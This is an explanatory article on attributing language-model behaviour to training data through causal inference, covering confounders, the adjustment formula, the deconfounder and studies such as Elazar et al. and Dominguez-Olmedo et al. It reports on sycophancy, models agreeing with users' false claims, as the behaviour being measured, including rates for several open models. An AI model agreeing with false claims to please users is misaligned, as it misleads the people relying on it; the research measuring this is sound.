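# Attributing Model Behaviour to Training Data with Substitute Confounders

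## Training data, model behaviour and hidden common causes

Training-data attribution is the study of how a model's training data affect its behaviour. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. Developers and outside researchers want to know which parts of that collection lead to which behaviours, for example whether more code improves reasoning or whether more forum posts make a model more likely to flatter its users.

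One way to investigate which ingredients cause a behaviour is to gather many finished models, record what went into each, and see which ingredients correlate with the behaviour. But the ingredients also correlate with each other. A developer who filters web pages strictly may also buy more books and take more care over the later stages of training. Strict filtering, books and good behaviour then appear in the same models, and the correlations alone do not show which ingredient caused the behaviour. Statisticians call a hidden common cause of this sort a confounder. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) proposed the deconfounder, which infers a substitute for the hidden factor from the pattern of the correlated causes and then adjusts for that substitute. They tried it on partly simulated data about smoking and about genes, and on real data about film casts. No published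 study appears to have applied it to the training data of neural networks, so any case for doing so has to combine results from statistics with results about how models learn.

### Why researchers compare existing models

Attributing a model's behaviour to its training data means answering a counterfactual question about what the model would do if the data had been different. The direct way to answer it is to change the data and retrain the model. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes as its ideal removing a subset of the data, repeating the same training procedure, and measuring the change in the model's loss (its penalty for predicting badly) on a test query. Two runs on identical data give somewhat different models because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes the usual target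 of attribution as an average over random runs.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes leave-one-out attribution, in which researchers remove a single training example, retrain the model, and record the difference in performance. This quickly adds up to a lot of computation, because a data set of n examples takes n retrainings, and methods that also credit interactions between examples face 2ⁿ possible subsets. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) belongs to a large body of work that tries to predict the outcome of retraining without doing it. Many such methods compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the model's weights. Computing them requires both the weights and the training examples, and people outside the company that built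 a model often have neither.

Outsiders do have many finished models to compare. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) catalogued 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024 in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They recorded each model's architecture and the share of its training data that came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic papers, then fitted regressions to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Including features beyond model size and the amount of training text cut the prediction error by roughly 3 to 28 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Relatively few of the developers had released their full training corpus, so Liu and colleagues also generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts with each model and sorted them by domain to estimate the mix of its training data. In the models they could check, the estimated web share had a correlation of 0.92 with the true share. Models that produced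 more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

That last result is close to an attribution claim, but Liu and colleagues call their analysis observational and say that causal claims need experiments. They ran a small experiment, with new models, on two of the findings. Existing models, they write, "intertwine a number of design decisions". Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, met the same obstacle with 106 models. Under one wording of the question, adding "right?" to a user's choice made the newer releases in five of six model families less likely to endorse it, whereas the oldest releases were as likely or more likely to endorse it with the addition. Newer models are usually also more capable, and developers of closed models do not publish parameter counts, so Parikh could not separate release date from capability and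 left the cause open.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher has 200 language models from many developers. For each model, she knows how many training tokens (word fragments) came from each of several domains: forums, encyclopedias, code, books and academic papers. The counts span several orders of magnitude, so she takes their logarithms. Each log count is a training-data feature, a measurable property of the model's training data. The behaviour she wants to explain is how often a model agrees with a user's false claim.

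Researchers already measure rates like this one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly on its own, adds a claim in favour of one wrong option, and counts how often the model switches to it. Results on such tests differ widely, even among models of similar size. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pushback with no content produced a sycophancy rate of 38.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.7 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 0.8 per cent in Gemma-2-9B-it.

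In the invented case, the domain counts depend on the developer's curation effort, which nobody has recorded. Developers who make a large effort remove most forum text and add encyclopedias and academic papers. After the main training run, they also add examples in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user, which lowers agreement with false claims regardless of the domain counts. Across the 200 models, encyclopedic text will therefore be associated with low agreement, even if adding encyclopedias to any given model's data would not affect its agreement.

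### Causes, potential outcomes and confounders

In the standard terms of causal inference, each model is a unit, or one row of the analysis. The domain counts are the causes, written as a list a = (a₁, …, aₘ), and the agreement rate is the outcome, Y. "Cause" here means candidate cause, since some of the counts may have no effect.

The potential outcome Yᵢ(a) is the rate that model i would show if its developer had used the mix a and left the rest of the project unchanged. Wang and Blei use films as an example, with actors as the causes and revenue as the outcome. The potential outcomes of *Star Wars* include what it would have earned with Robert Redford in place of Harrison Ford. For each unit, the data contain only the potential outcome for the mix the developer used, so researchers aim to estimate averages over many units. Attribution researchers also limit their claims. *GUDA* (2026),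 a method for image generators, uses "counterfactual" only in the operational sense of comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without one group of data. It makes no claim about a single unit in a causal model.

The do-operator expresses a potential outcome as an action. P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution of Y that would result if somebody set the mix to a in every model, whereas P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of Y among models that happen to have that mix. The SAS manual page *The CAUSALGRAPH Procedure* gives the equivalence between potential-outcome notation and do-notation as P(Y(x) = y) = P(Y = y | do(X = x)).

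A confounder influences both a cause and the outcome, so the two correlate even if neither produces the other. Genre is a confounder in the film data, since action films cast certain actors and tend to earn more than comedies. A shared confounder, such as curation effort, affects several of the causes under study, while a single-cause confounder affects only one. Suppose some developers own a forum site, train on its posts, and also use its upvotes to decide which answers to reward in later training. If upvotes favour agreeable answers, ownership raises both the forum count and the agreement rate without changing the counts for code, books and encyclopedias. Wang and Blei have to assume that there are no unobserved single-cause confounders, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

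To get from P(Y | A = a) to P(Y | do(A = a)), a researcher who has recorded some variables X relies on ignorability. Given X, the causes must be independent of the potential outcomes:

A ⫫ Y(a) | X, for every a.

In the example, where X is curation effort, this means that among developers who put in equal effort, those who chose different mixes would have had the same distribution of agreement rates if they had all chosen the same mix. Data cannot confirm this condition because it concerns potential outcomes that nobody observes. The researcher also needs overlap, or positivity, which means that every mix must be possible at every level of effort. D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, writes this as P(A = a | U) > 0 for every a, where U is the confounder.

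### Adjusting for a confounder on record

If U is on record and satisfies both conditions, the effect of the mix follows from the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(Y | a, u) P(u)

Pearl (2014) derives the formula in one step. The joint distribution of the three variables is the product of P(u), how common each level of effort is; P(a | u), how developers at that level choose their mix; and P(y | a, u), how behaviour depends on both. An intervention overrides the developers' choice, so P(a | u) drops out. Summing the remaining product over u gives the formula.

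In this simplified example, the amount of forum text is either "little" or "much", and curation effort is either "low" or "high". Y is agreement with one randomly drawn false claim, so for each combination of forum text and curation effort, the probability of Y equals the average agreement rate of the models with that combination.

| | Little forum text | Much forum text |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort (120 models) | 40 models, 40% agreement | 80 models, 45% agreement |
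| High effort (80 models) | 60 models, 10% agreement | 20 models, 15% agreement |
| All 200 models | 100 models, 22% agreement | 100 models, 39% agreement |

A researcher who sees only the bottom row finds a gap of 17 percentage points between models with much forum text and models with little. Within each level of effort the gap is 5 points. The formula weights each level by its share of all 200 models, 0.6 for low effort and 0.4 for high:

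P(agree | do(much)) = 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.33

P(agree | do(little)) = 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.28

The difference is 5 points, and the other 12 come from curation effort. The bottom row averages the same four cells with different weights. Low-effort developers made 80 of the 100 models with much forum text but only 40 of the 100 with little, so the raw comparison is between models made mostly by low-effort developers and models made mostly by high-effort ones.

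Without overlap, some cells would be empty. If every low-effort developer had used a lot of forum text, for example, the top-left cell would contain no models, and the 40 per cent would have to come from an assumption about the shape of the relation. Sparse cells are a practical problem even where overlap holds. Ten domains, each at two levels, give 1,024 possible mixes for every level of effort, with only 200 models to spread over them.

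In the example, nobody recorded the effort labels, so only the bottom row is observed. That row is consistent with an effect of 5 points, but also with an effect of 17 points and no confounding, or with an effect of zero and confounding responsible for the whole gap. D'Amour calls an effect identified when one can write it entirely in terms of observable distributions. With U hidden, the right-hand side of the adjustment formula contains terms that nobody can estimate from the data, so the effect is not identified without further assumptions.

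### Prompts, shortcuts and the analyst's own error

Two other lines of research use similar words for different problems. Input-feature attribution studies which parts of a prompt or an image drove a particular output. It keeps the trained model fixed, so its scores don't show what a model would do after training on less forum text. Zhang and colleagues cite an early method that covers patches of an image with grey squares and records how the prediction changes. The counterpart for the invented models would be to delete "I'm certain that" from the user's message and see whether the same model still agrees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the task as splitting one prediction into contributions from each input feature, and warns that most such scores are associations relative to some reference distribution, which become causal effects only under assumptions that researchers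 rarely state. Hidden confounders are a problem in this field too, and in *Data-faithful Feature Attribution*, Sun, Xia and Liu (2024) train a model designed to be free of them before they score its inputs.

The other related problem is the model's own learning of spurious correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature irrelevant to the intended task, and says a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. For example, a classifier takes a shortcut if it tells waterbirds from landbirds by the water in the background. Language models take shortcuts based on grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that a model which answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?",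 a nonsense string with the same sequence of parts of speech. Some machine-learning papers call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", but the 2024 paper recommends reserving that word for its causal meaning.

On the question-and-answer site Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays score higher than answers posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. For an experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) put "Happy Monday!" in front of every Monday answer and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers. On 3,000 new questions, these models wrote "Happy" in 21.2 per cent of their replies, compared with 13.7 per cent for models trained only to imitate the answers and 1.1 per cent for the original model.

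The greeting has nothing to do with an answer's quality, so the models had learned a spurious correlation. An analyst would still be right to attribute the habit to the greetings in the training data, because the original model, which never saw them, hardly ever wrote the word. The learned correlation is a fact about the model, and a correct attribution should report it. An attribution error would be, for example, crediting forum text with 17 points of agreement when it produces 5. The weekday in Loghmani's data links wording to votes across the answers in one training set, whereas curation effort in the invented example links domain counts to behaviour across 200 models. Curation effort would mislead the researcher even if none of those models had learned a shortcut.

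## Where confounding enters: comparing models, facts or retrained copies

A training run is a computation with a determinate result. If a researcher fixes the data, the recipe (architecture, learning rate, number of steps and so on) and the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, she gets the same model every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. In symbols,

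Y = f(D, R, s)

where D is the data, R the recipe, s the seed and Y the behaviour of the finished model. If she changes D and keeps R and s, any change in Y comes from D, which leaves no room for a confounder.

Confounders appear when the researcher compares units that differ for reasons she did not control. In the invented example of 200 models, developers who put more encyclopedic text into the main training run also changed the later stages of training, so their models differ in both respects. The training process f is the same whether or not she controlled the differences. The confounding comes from how the units came to differ, which depends on the kind of unit she compares.

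| Comparison | Unit | Causes | Outcome | Likely hidden factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | One trained model | Tokens or shares from each domain | Benchmark score, agreement rate | Developer, compute, date, a common teacher model |
| Facts within one model | One fact, or one prompt about it | How often the fact or its parts appear in the data | Whether the model gives a certain answer | Popularity of the entity, topic |
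| Retrained copies | One copy trained on randomly drawn data | Which examples, or how much of each domain, the draw included | Any measured behaviour | None by design |

### Existing models

A developer with a larger computing budget trains larger models on more tokens. In the invented example, a bigger budget raises the counts for forums, code and books together, and it also makes the model more capable. Researchers can adjust for budget when developers publish parameter and token counts. For their study of 92 open models, Liu and colleagues accepted only models for which both counts were known.

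The habits of a developer or a period are harder to record as variables, and so is the use of a shared teacher model. Some developers train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, the teacher. Two developers who use the same teacher get similar text, and their models may also pick up its habits, including how readily it agrees with people. The teacher would then influence both the measured data mix and the behaviour. This may have happened among the 92 models. Liu and colleagues observed that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as the Phi and SmolLM families, produce more question words, and that question-heavy output is associated with better scores on ARC Challenge (school science questions) and Winogrande (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to). Questions in the training data may help a model answer questions. But the teacher's text may also help for some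 other reason, and in a regression on question words the benefit would still appear to come from the questions.

Liu and colleagues also expect selection effects among open models, since people tend to release a model when it does well. They tested for one form of publication bias, in which noisy estimates attract attention because they look large, and found that it did not change their conclusions about architecture. They write that they cannot comment on designs that nobody trained or reported.

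Liu and colleagues measured web-like text in the models' output and linked it to poor TruthfulQA scores. Both are behaviours of the same model, so anything that changes how a model writes could affect both. The close match between estimated and true web shares makes such confounding less worrying but does not rule it out.

Their experiment is better evidence. They trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixes of data from one corpus, Dolma, for 10 billion tokens each. Their analysis of the 92 existing models had suggested that about 8 per cent code is best for language inference alone, that 15 to 25 per cent balances language against programming, and that more web text lowers TruthfulQA scores. The new runs mostly agreed, except that one measure of loss on TruthfulQA was slightly better with 50 per cent web text than with 30, although accuracy fell, as predicted. The models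 were small and were stopped a tenth of the way through their planned training, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

#### A hidden difference in the training data

A hidden data difference can account for an entire gap between groups of models, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed. They compared 56 base models, meaning models before any tuning for chat, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The outcomes were accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted

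A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pretraining (the main training run), cₑ is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

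Newer developers might have learned to use compute better, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected a narrower cause, which they call training on the test task. The term covers practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data, rewriting documents as questions and answers, or choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmarks. It does not include leaking the test questions. These practices began to appear in technical reports in late 2023, but outsiders cannot measure how much any one model was trained this way.

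They therefore gave every model the same preparation, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, with each set repeated three times. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and the gap between the groups shrank to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Compute still predicted accuracy very well afterwards, so the preparation had not pushed all the models to the same score.

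The researchers also produced the gap on purpose. They trained copies of the older models for one pass over the task data, and the copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the advantage that newer models had shown. In another test they changed only the form of the questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation. With the same questions in multiple-choice form, newer models led by 11 to 12 points, so much of what looked like knowledge was practice with the format.

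One of their robustness checks, which splits the models by language, resembles an attribution problem. At equal compute, models trained on a mixture of English and Chinese beat the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same preparation, the difference fell to about one point on each test. Most of the original difference apparently arose because the developers who used more Chinese text had also used more test-like data. An analyst with only the original figures could wrongly conclude that Chinese text improves mathematics.

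Although the title contains the word "confounds", test-task training is a mediator in the causal graph that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues draw. The training date influences compute and test-task training, and all three influence accuracy, so test-task training carries part of the date's effect. They estimate this part at 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and the part that bypasses test-task training at −0.4 and 0.0. The standard error on the last figure is 3.2 points, so a direct effect of several points on GSM8K is still possible. If the question is instead how Chinese text affects the score, test-like data can be a nuisance rather than part of the answer. The developer's general approach influences both the language mix and the amount of test-like data, so it is a confounder, and it affects the score through the test-like data.

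The adjustment depends on saturation, the point after which more test-like data has no effect. Some models had already trained on such data, so giving every model the same preparation makes them equal only if it brings them all to that point. Older models caught up with newer ones after the preparation, which is some evidence that it did.

A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), removes one practical obstacle, the need for a suitable set of task examples. It uses a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) instead. After this training, model rankings that had differed between related benchmarks agreed more closely, about as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning. Like the original, the method removes the hidden difference by further training. It does not estimate how much test-like data each model had seen.

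#### Using correlations to choose data

Other researchers have used correlations across existing models to choose new training data. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, took 90 models from a public leaderboard and text from tens of thousands of web domains, such as wikipedia.org or arxiv.org. They did not know what the models had trained on. In place of each model's data mix they used its loss on text from each domain, on the reasoning that a model which predicts a domain's text well has in some sense learned that domain. Their model of benchmark error is

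y = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + ε)

where xⱼ is the loss on domain j, θⱼ is the weight of that domain, f is any increasing function, and ε is noise independent of the losses. To score a domain, they go through pairs of models and check whether the one with the higher benchmark error also ranks higher in loss on that domain. Then they take the domains with the highest scores, using each text once, until they have enough tokens.

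Assuming independent noise means assuming no hidden confounding. Training on the test task could violate this assumption. A developer who adds question-and-answer data may lower a model's benchmark error by more than its losses on web pages would suggest, and also lower its loss on question-and-answer sites. Those sites would then look more useful than they are.

The losses are also correlated with each other, which causes trouble even without a hidden confounder. Thrush and colleagues start from a theorem for the case where the losses are independent standard normal variables. In that case E[y·xⱼ] = c·θⱼ for some positive constant c, so a simple correlation reveals each domain's weight. If the losses are correlated, the same calculation gives

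E[y·xⱼ] = c · Σₖ ρⱼₖ θₖ

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between the losses on domains j and k. Suppose only domain 1 matters, so that θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9. Domain 2 then receives 90 per cent of the credit that domain 1 receives. A regression on both domains would separate them, but 90 models are far too few for a regression on tens of thousands of domains without further assumptions.

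Thrush and colleagues tested their selections by training new models on them. In tests on eight benchmarks with models of 160 million parameters, their method beat DSIR, a popular method that matches word statistics, on every benchmark and equalled the best hand-built filter from a large public comparison. They then preregistered further experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and an average over 22 benchmarks. In these, their method beat the hand-built filter when both started from a raw pool of text, and the two were close when the pool had already been heavily filtered.

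These results are strong evidence that the correlations are useful for selecting data, but much weaker evidence about what caused any existing model's score. Selection depends only on the order of the domains, which stays roughly the same if greater compute lowers the loss on every domain to a similar degree and so raises all the scores together. But attribution requires the size of each effect, and the same compute would inflate every estimate. Thrush and colleagues also point out that because nobody knows the data mixes of these models, observation alone cannot show how a mix changes the losses.

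### Facts and prompts within one model

With a single model and its training corpus, a researcher can ask why the model gets some facts right and others wrong. The training recipe and seed are the same for every fact, so neither can be a confounder, but popularity can. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) searched a corpus and found Edmonton and Alberta together in 7,147 sentences, and Jayapura and Papua together in 112. In their illustration, the model is asked in two different wordings which province has Edmonton as its capital, and it answers "Alberta" both times. For Jayapura, it answers "Indonesia" to one wording and "Nepal" to the other.

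The model may answer correctly because many sentences contain both names. But a famous city also has more maps, lists and passing mentions, and many of these could teach a model the answer without putting both names in one sentence. Inside a single model, a hidden factor such as fame can confound the result only through text that the researcher did not count, or through the prompt, if people write clearer questions about familiar things.

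Elazar and colleagues studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in a missing word, so the prompt is a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" followed by a blank. A unit in their analysis is a combination of a subject, an object, a relation and a wording. They tested three causes, each of them a yes-or-no property of the training data:

- whether the exact sentence appears in the corpus;
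- whether the object is the one that appears most often with this wording, whatever the subject;
- whether the object is the one that appears most often with this subject, whatever the wording.

The outcome is whether the model's answer matches that object. They needed to count sentences in the training data, so they could use only models whose data were available, in this case Wikipedia and a collection of books. RoBERTa's original data were not public, so they trained their own version of the model.

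To decide what to adjust for, they drew a causal graph, revising it until they agreed. In outline, a subject, an object and a relation form a statement that may be true of the world. True statements influence how often the two names appear together. The names, their frequency and the available wordings produce sentences, the sentences make up the corpus, and the corpus trains the model. Finally the model and the prompt produce an answer. Applying the standard rules for such graphs, they obtained a different set of adjustments for each cause. For the exact sentence they adjust for the wording, the truth of the statement and the number of sentences that the subject and object share. For the most frequent object with a wording, they adjust for whether the full sentence appears in the corpus. For the most frequent object with a subject, the formula is

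P(match | do(top)) = Σ꜀ P(match | top, c) P(c)

where "top" means that the object is the subject's most frequent companion and c is the number of shared sentences, sorted into five bins.

The web browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. Elazar and colleagues compare the top object, Apple, with the runner-up, Google, under the same subject and wording. Asked to fill in the blank after "Safari is a product of", the model answers "Apple", which counts as a match for the top object. But Apple is also the right answer, so a model that had learned the facts would score the same. They therefore added wordings for which the fact does not hold, such as "Safari was sold to". The model in the illustration answers "Boeing" there, which matches neither object. A hypothetical model that always answers correctly would show an effect of only 0.23 points in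 this design.

The table below shows the estimated effects in percentage points. The last row gives the range for untrained models with random weights.

| Model | Exact sentence | Top object for the wording | Top object for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs (mean of 25) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT (four sizes) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
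| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| Untrained models | −0.77 to 0.08 | −3.52 to 3.58 | −0.12 to 0.48 |

If the graph is right, making an object the one that appears most often with the subject raises the chance that BERT-base will give it as the answer by 18.5 points, far outside the range for untrained models. The smallest ALBERT figure for wordings, 3.1 points, is within that range, so it is weak evidence of an effect. These figures are averages, and the effect varies widely between topics. In the MultiBERTs, the effect of being the object most often seen with the subject was 57.6 points for questions about capitals and almost zero for questions about occupations.

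The 25 MultiBERTs were trained with different random starting weights and data orderings, and their estimates for the subject's top companion have a standard deviation of only 0.58 points. This shows that the result does not depend on a particular random seed. It is not evidence against confounding, because all 25 models learned from the same corpus, and a factor that Elazar and colleagues missed would bias all the models' estimates in the same way.

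Each comparison of the top object with the runner-up keeps the subject and wording fixed, so the subject's fame cannot explain the difference, but the object's fame might. France appears often in the corpus, which makes it a likely top companion for many subjects, and a model may also favour "France" as a general answer to questions about countries. The formula has no term for how common the object is on its own. The adjustment also puts every count above 1,000 in the same bin, so it treats the 31,535 sentences Paris shares with France as equal to the 3,042 it shares with Germany.

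Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of studies like theirs and say they cannot test their key assumption, that they have observed every common influence. A sensitivity analysis would calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result, but they left this to future work.

Their three causes raise separate questions, each with its own adjustment. To use the deconfounder, a researcher would need several causes for each fact at once, such as its number of mentions in encyclopedias, news, forums and books. Fame would raise all four counts, creating a shared pattern that a factor model could fit.

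### Retrained copies

In the remaining comparison the researcher makes the units herself. She draws many data sets at random, trains a copy of the model on each, and relates the contents of the draws to the behaviour of the copies. Let u stand for anything else that could affect behaviour, such as the seed or the machine. Because a lottery chose the data, u has the same distribution whatever the draw a, so P(u | a) = P(u). Then

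P(Y | a) = Σᵤ P(Y | a, u) P(u | a) = Σᵤ P(Y | a, u) P(u) = P(Y | do(a))

The last step is the adjustment formula. The observed average already equals the causal average, and the researcher does not need to measure u or even know what it is.

If she draws each domain's amount independently, the causes have no common source either, and any correlation between them is due to chance. A factor model would find no real pattern in them, and the deconfounder would have nothing to correct.

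This protection covers only what the lottery decides. If some copies train badly and the researcher drops them, or retunes the learning rate for some mixes and not for others, the recipe again varies with the data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues met a small version of this problem when they gave all their models the same task data. Accuracy fell after fine-tuning in several models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and the Qwen 2 family, so they used a lower learning rate for those. All of these were newer models, which the study was comparing with older ones. To check the effect, they tried five learning rates on the MMLU preparation data and gave each newer model the best one, while the older models kept their original settings. The estimated difference moved from about half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, so the choice of learning rate had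 hardly affected the comparison.

Researchers accept confounded comparisons mainly because retraining is expensive. Thrush and colleagues estimate that using retraining to relate data mixes to a hard benchmark such as MMLU can cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, because each copy must be large enough to score above chance, and models with a billion parameters often don't. Elazar and colleagues regard changing the counts and retraining as the classic test, but they used observational data because that test was impractical for the models they studied.

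### Substitute confounders in neural-network research

An arXiv search in October 2026 found no study that infers a substitute confounder from training-data features and uses it to explain a model's behaviour. The search was narrow and could have missed studies that use other terms. The studies described above instead adjust for recorded factors, assume that no others matter, or remove a suspected difference through further training.

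The closest use of the deconfounder with a neural network is *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021). Visual grounding is the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, such as "the dog on the left". The method treats the features of the phrase as the causes and the location in the image as the outcome. A generative model supplies a substitute Ĝ that makes the features of the phrase R independent of each other:

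P(R | Ĝ) = Πᵢ P(Rᵢ | Ĝ)

The system then averages its predictions over values of Ĝ. Its units are pairs of phrases and images, its causes are properties of the model's input, and it aims to stop a model from learning misleading associations between phrases and locations. The method relies on the argument that a confounder missing from Ĝ would leave some features of the phrase dependent on each other. This argument covers only confounders that influence several features because, as Wang and Blei point out, the independence can hold even when an unobserved confounder affects a single cause.

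Hidden confounders also arise in research on a network's internal parts, but there researchers can intervene directly, which is seldom practical for training data. *CRAFT* (2026) studies medical models that read both images and text, and traces their errors to particular activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. It proposes hidden confounders that include overlapping wording and ambiguous images, treats them as impossible to measure directly, and rules out adjusting for them with observational data. Instead, it replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a clean run and records how the answer changes. Each replacement takes one more pass through a trained network, whereas the equivalent change to training data requires a new training run.

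## How a substitute confounder is built and used

Nobody recorded curation effort in the invented example of 200 models, but it left a trace in the correlations between the domain counts. Wang and Blei's deconfounder works from such correlations in four steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the causes. In such a model each unit has a hidden value z, and the causes are independent of each other given z.
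2. Check the model by hiding some of the causes and predicting them from the rest. If it predicts badly, try another factor model.
3. Compute the expected z for each unit from its causes. This number, ẑ, is the substitute confounder.
4. Regress the outcome on the causes and ẑ.

### Fitting the factor model

A factor model satisfies

p(a₁, …, aₘ | z) = Πⱼ p(aⱼ | z)

so any correlation between the causes has to come from differences in z. For causes on a continuous scale, the simplest choice is probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA). With one hidden variable it is

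z ~ N(0, 1)

aⱼ | z ~ N(θⱼz, σ²)

where N(μ, v) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. In the example, aⱼ is the log count for domain j minus its average over the 200 models. The loading θⱼ is the change in that log count per unit of z, and σ² is the variance that z leaves unexplained. Under this model two domains have covariance θⱼθₖ, and each domain has variance θⱼ² + σ². The researcher chooses the loadings and σ² that make the observed counts most probable, which brings these variances and covariances close to the observed ones.

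Suppose she uses base-10 logarithms and finds σ² = 0.5 and the loadings in the table below. Forum and encyclopedic text then have a correlation of −1/1.5, or about −0.67. Multiplying the density of z by the densities of the five counts and completing the square gives

ẑ = E[z | a] = Σⱼ θⱼaⱼ / (Σⱼ θⱼ² + σ²)

For the model in the table, the numerator is 4.0 and the denominator is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, so ẑ = 1. The fourth column lists each loading multiplied by ẑ. Wang and Blei call these values the reconstructed causes.

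| Domain | Loading θⱼ | Log count, relative to average | Reconstructed from ẑ = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Code | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Books | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Academic papers | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The five counts give only a rough estimate of z. Its remaining variance is σ²/(Σⱼθⱼ² + σ²) = 0.125, so its standard deviation is 0.35, compared with 1 across all developers.

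### The predictive check

To check the factor model, Wang and Blei hide a random subset of the causes for each unit, fit the model to the others, and draw replacement values for the hidden causes from the fitted model. They then compute the expected log probability of the real values and of each set of replacements. The predictive score is the share of replacement sets that are less probable than the real values. A score near 0.5 is ideal. A score near zero means that the real values are less probable under the model than almost all the replacements. Wang and Blei accept scores above 0.1, a threshold they describe as subjective.

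If the researcher hides the encyclopedia count in the table, the other four counts give ẑ = 3.5/3.0 ≈ 1.17. The model then predicts an encyclopedia count of 1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.82. The actual count, 0.5, is less than one standard deviation away, so it gives no reason to reject the model.

### Adjusting for the substitute

For the last step, Wang and Blei fit a function f(a, ẑ) that predicts the outcome, often a linear one:

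f(a, ẑ) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ + γẑ

In a variant that did better in their smoking study, the reconstructed causes take the place of ẑ. They then average over the units' substitutes,

E[Y(a)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(a, ẑᵢ)

which is the adjustment formula with ẑ in place of the recorded confounder. To express their uncertainty about z, they draw many values of it for each unit and repeat the regression with each draw.

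Suppose that ten times as much forum text actually adds 2 points to a model's agreement rate, one standard deviation of curation effort subtracts 10 points, and the other four domains have no effect. Suppose also that z in the fitted model matches effort. With plenty of data, a regression of agreement on forum text alone would estimate an effect of 8.7 points, because more forum text tends to go with less curation effort. Adding ẑ to the regression would lower the estimate to the correct 2 points.

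This works only because the other domains have no effect. If a tenfold increase in encyclopedic text subtracted 3 points, the same regression would give 0.8 for forum text, because the two counts are still correlated among models with equal ẑ. Including all five counts to correct this leaves least squares without a unique solution, because ẑ is a weighted sum of those counts and many combinations of coefficients fit equally well. In their genetic study, Wang and Blei add a penalty on large coefficients, which selects one solution.

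### What a deep generative model changes

Probabilistic PCA assumes that each extra unit of effort changes the log count of forum text by the same amount. If moderately careful developers keep forum text and the most careful remove almost all of it, a single linear factor cannot fit the pattern and leaves some of the dependence unexplained.

A deep generative model has several layers of hidden variables, with non-linear functions between them. Wang and Blei use deep exponential families, in which each layer sets the parameters of distributions such as the gamma or the Poisson for the layer below, and the lowest layer generates the causes. Because ẑ usually has no exact formula, they approximate it by variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the true distribution of z. This ẑ is a curved function of the causes, so a linear regression on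 the causes and ẑ can have a unique solution, but the regression separates ẑ from the causes only by that curvature.

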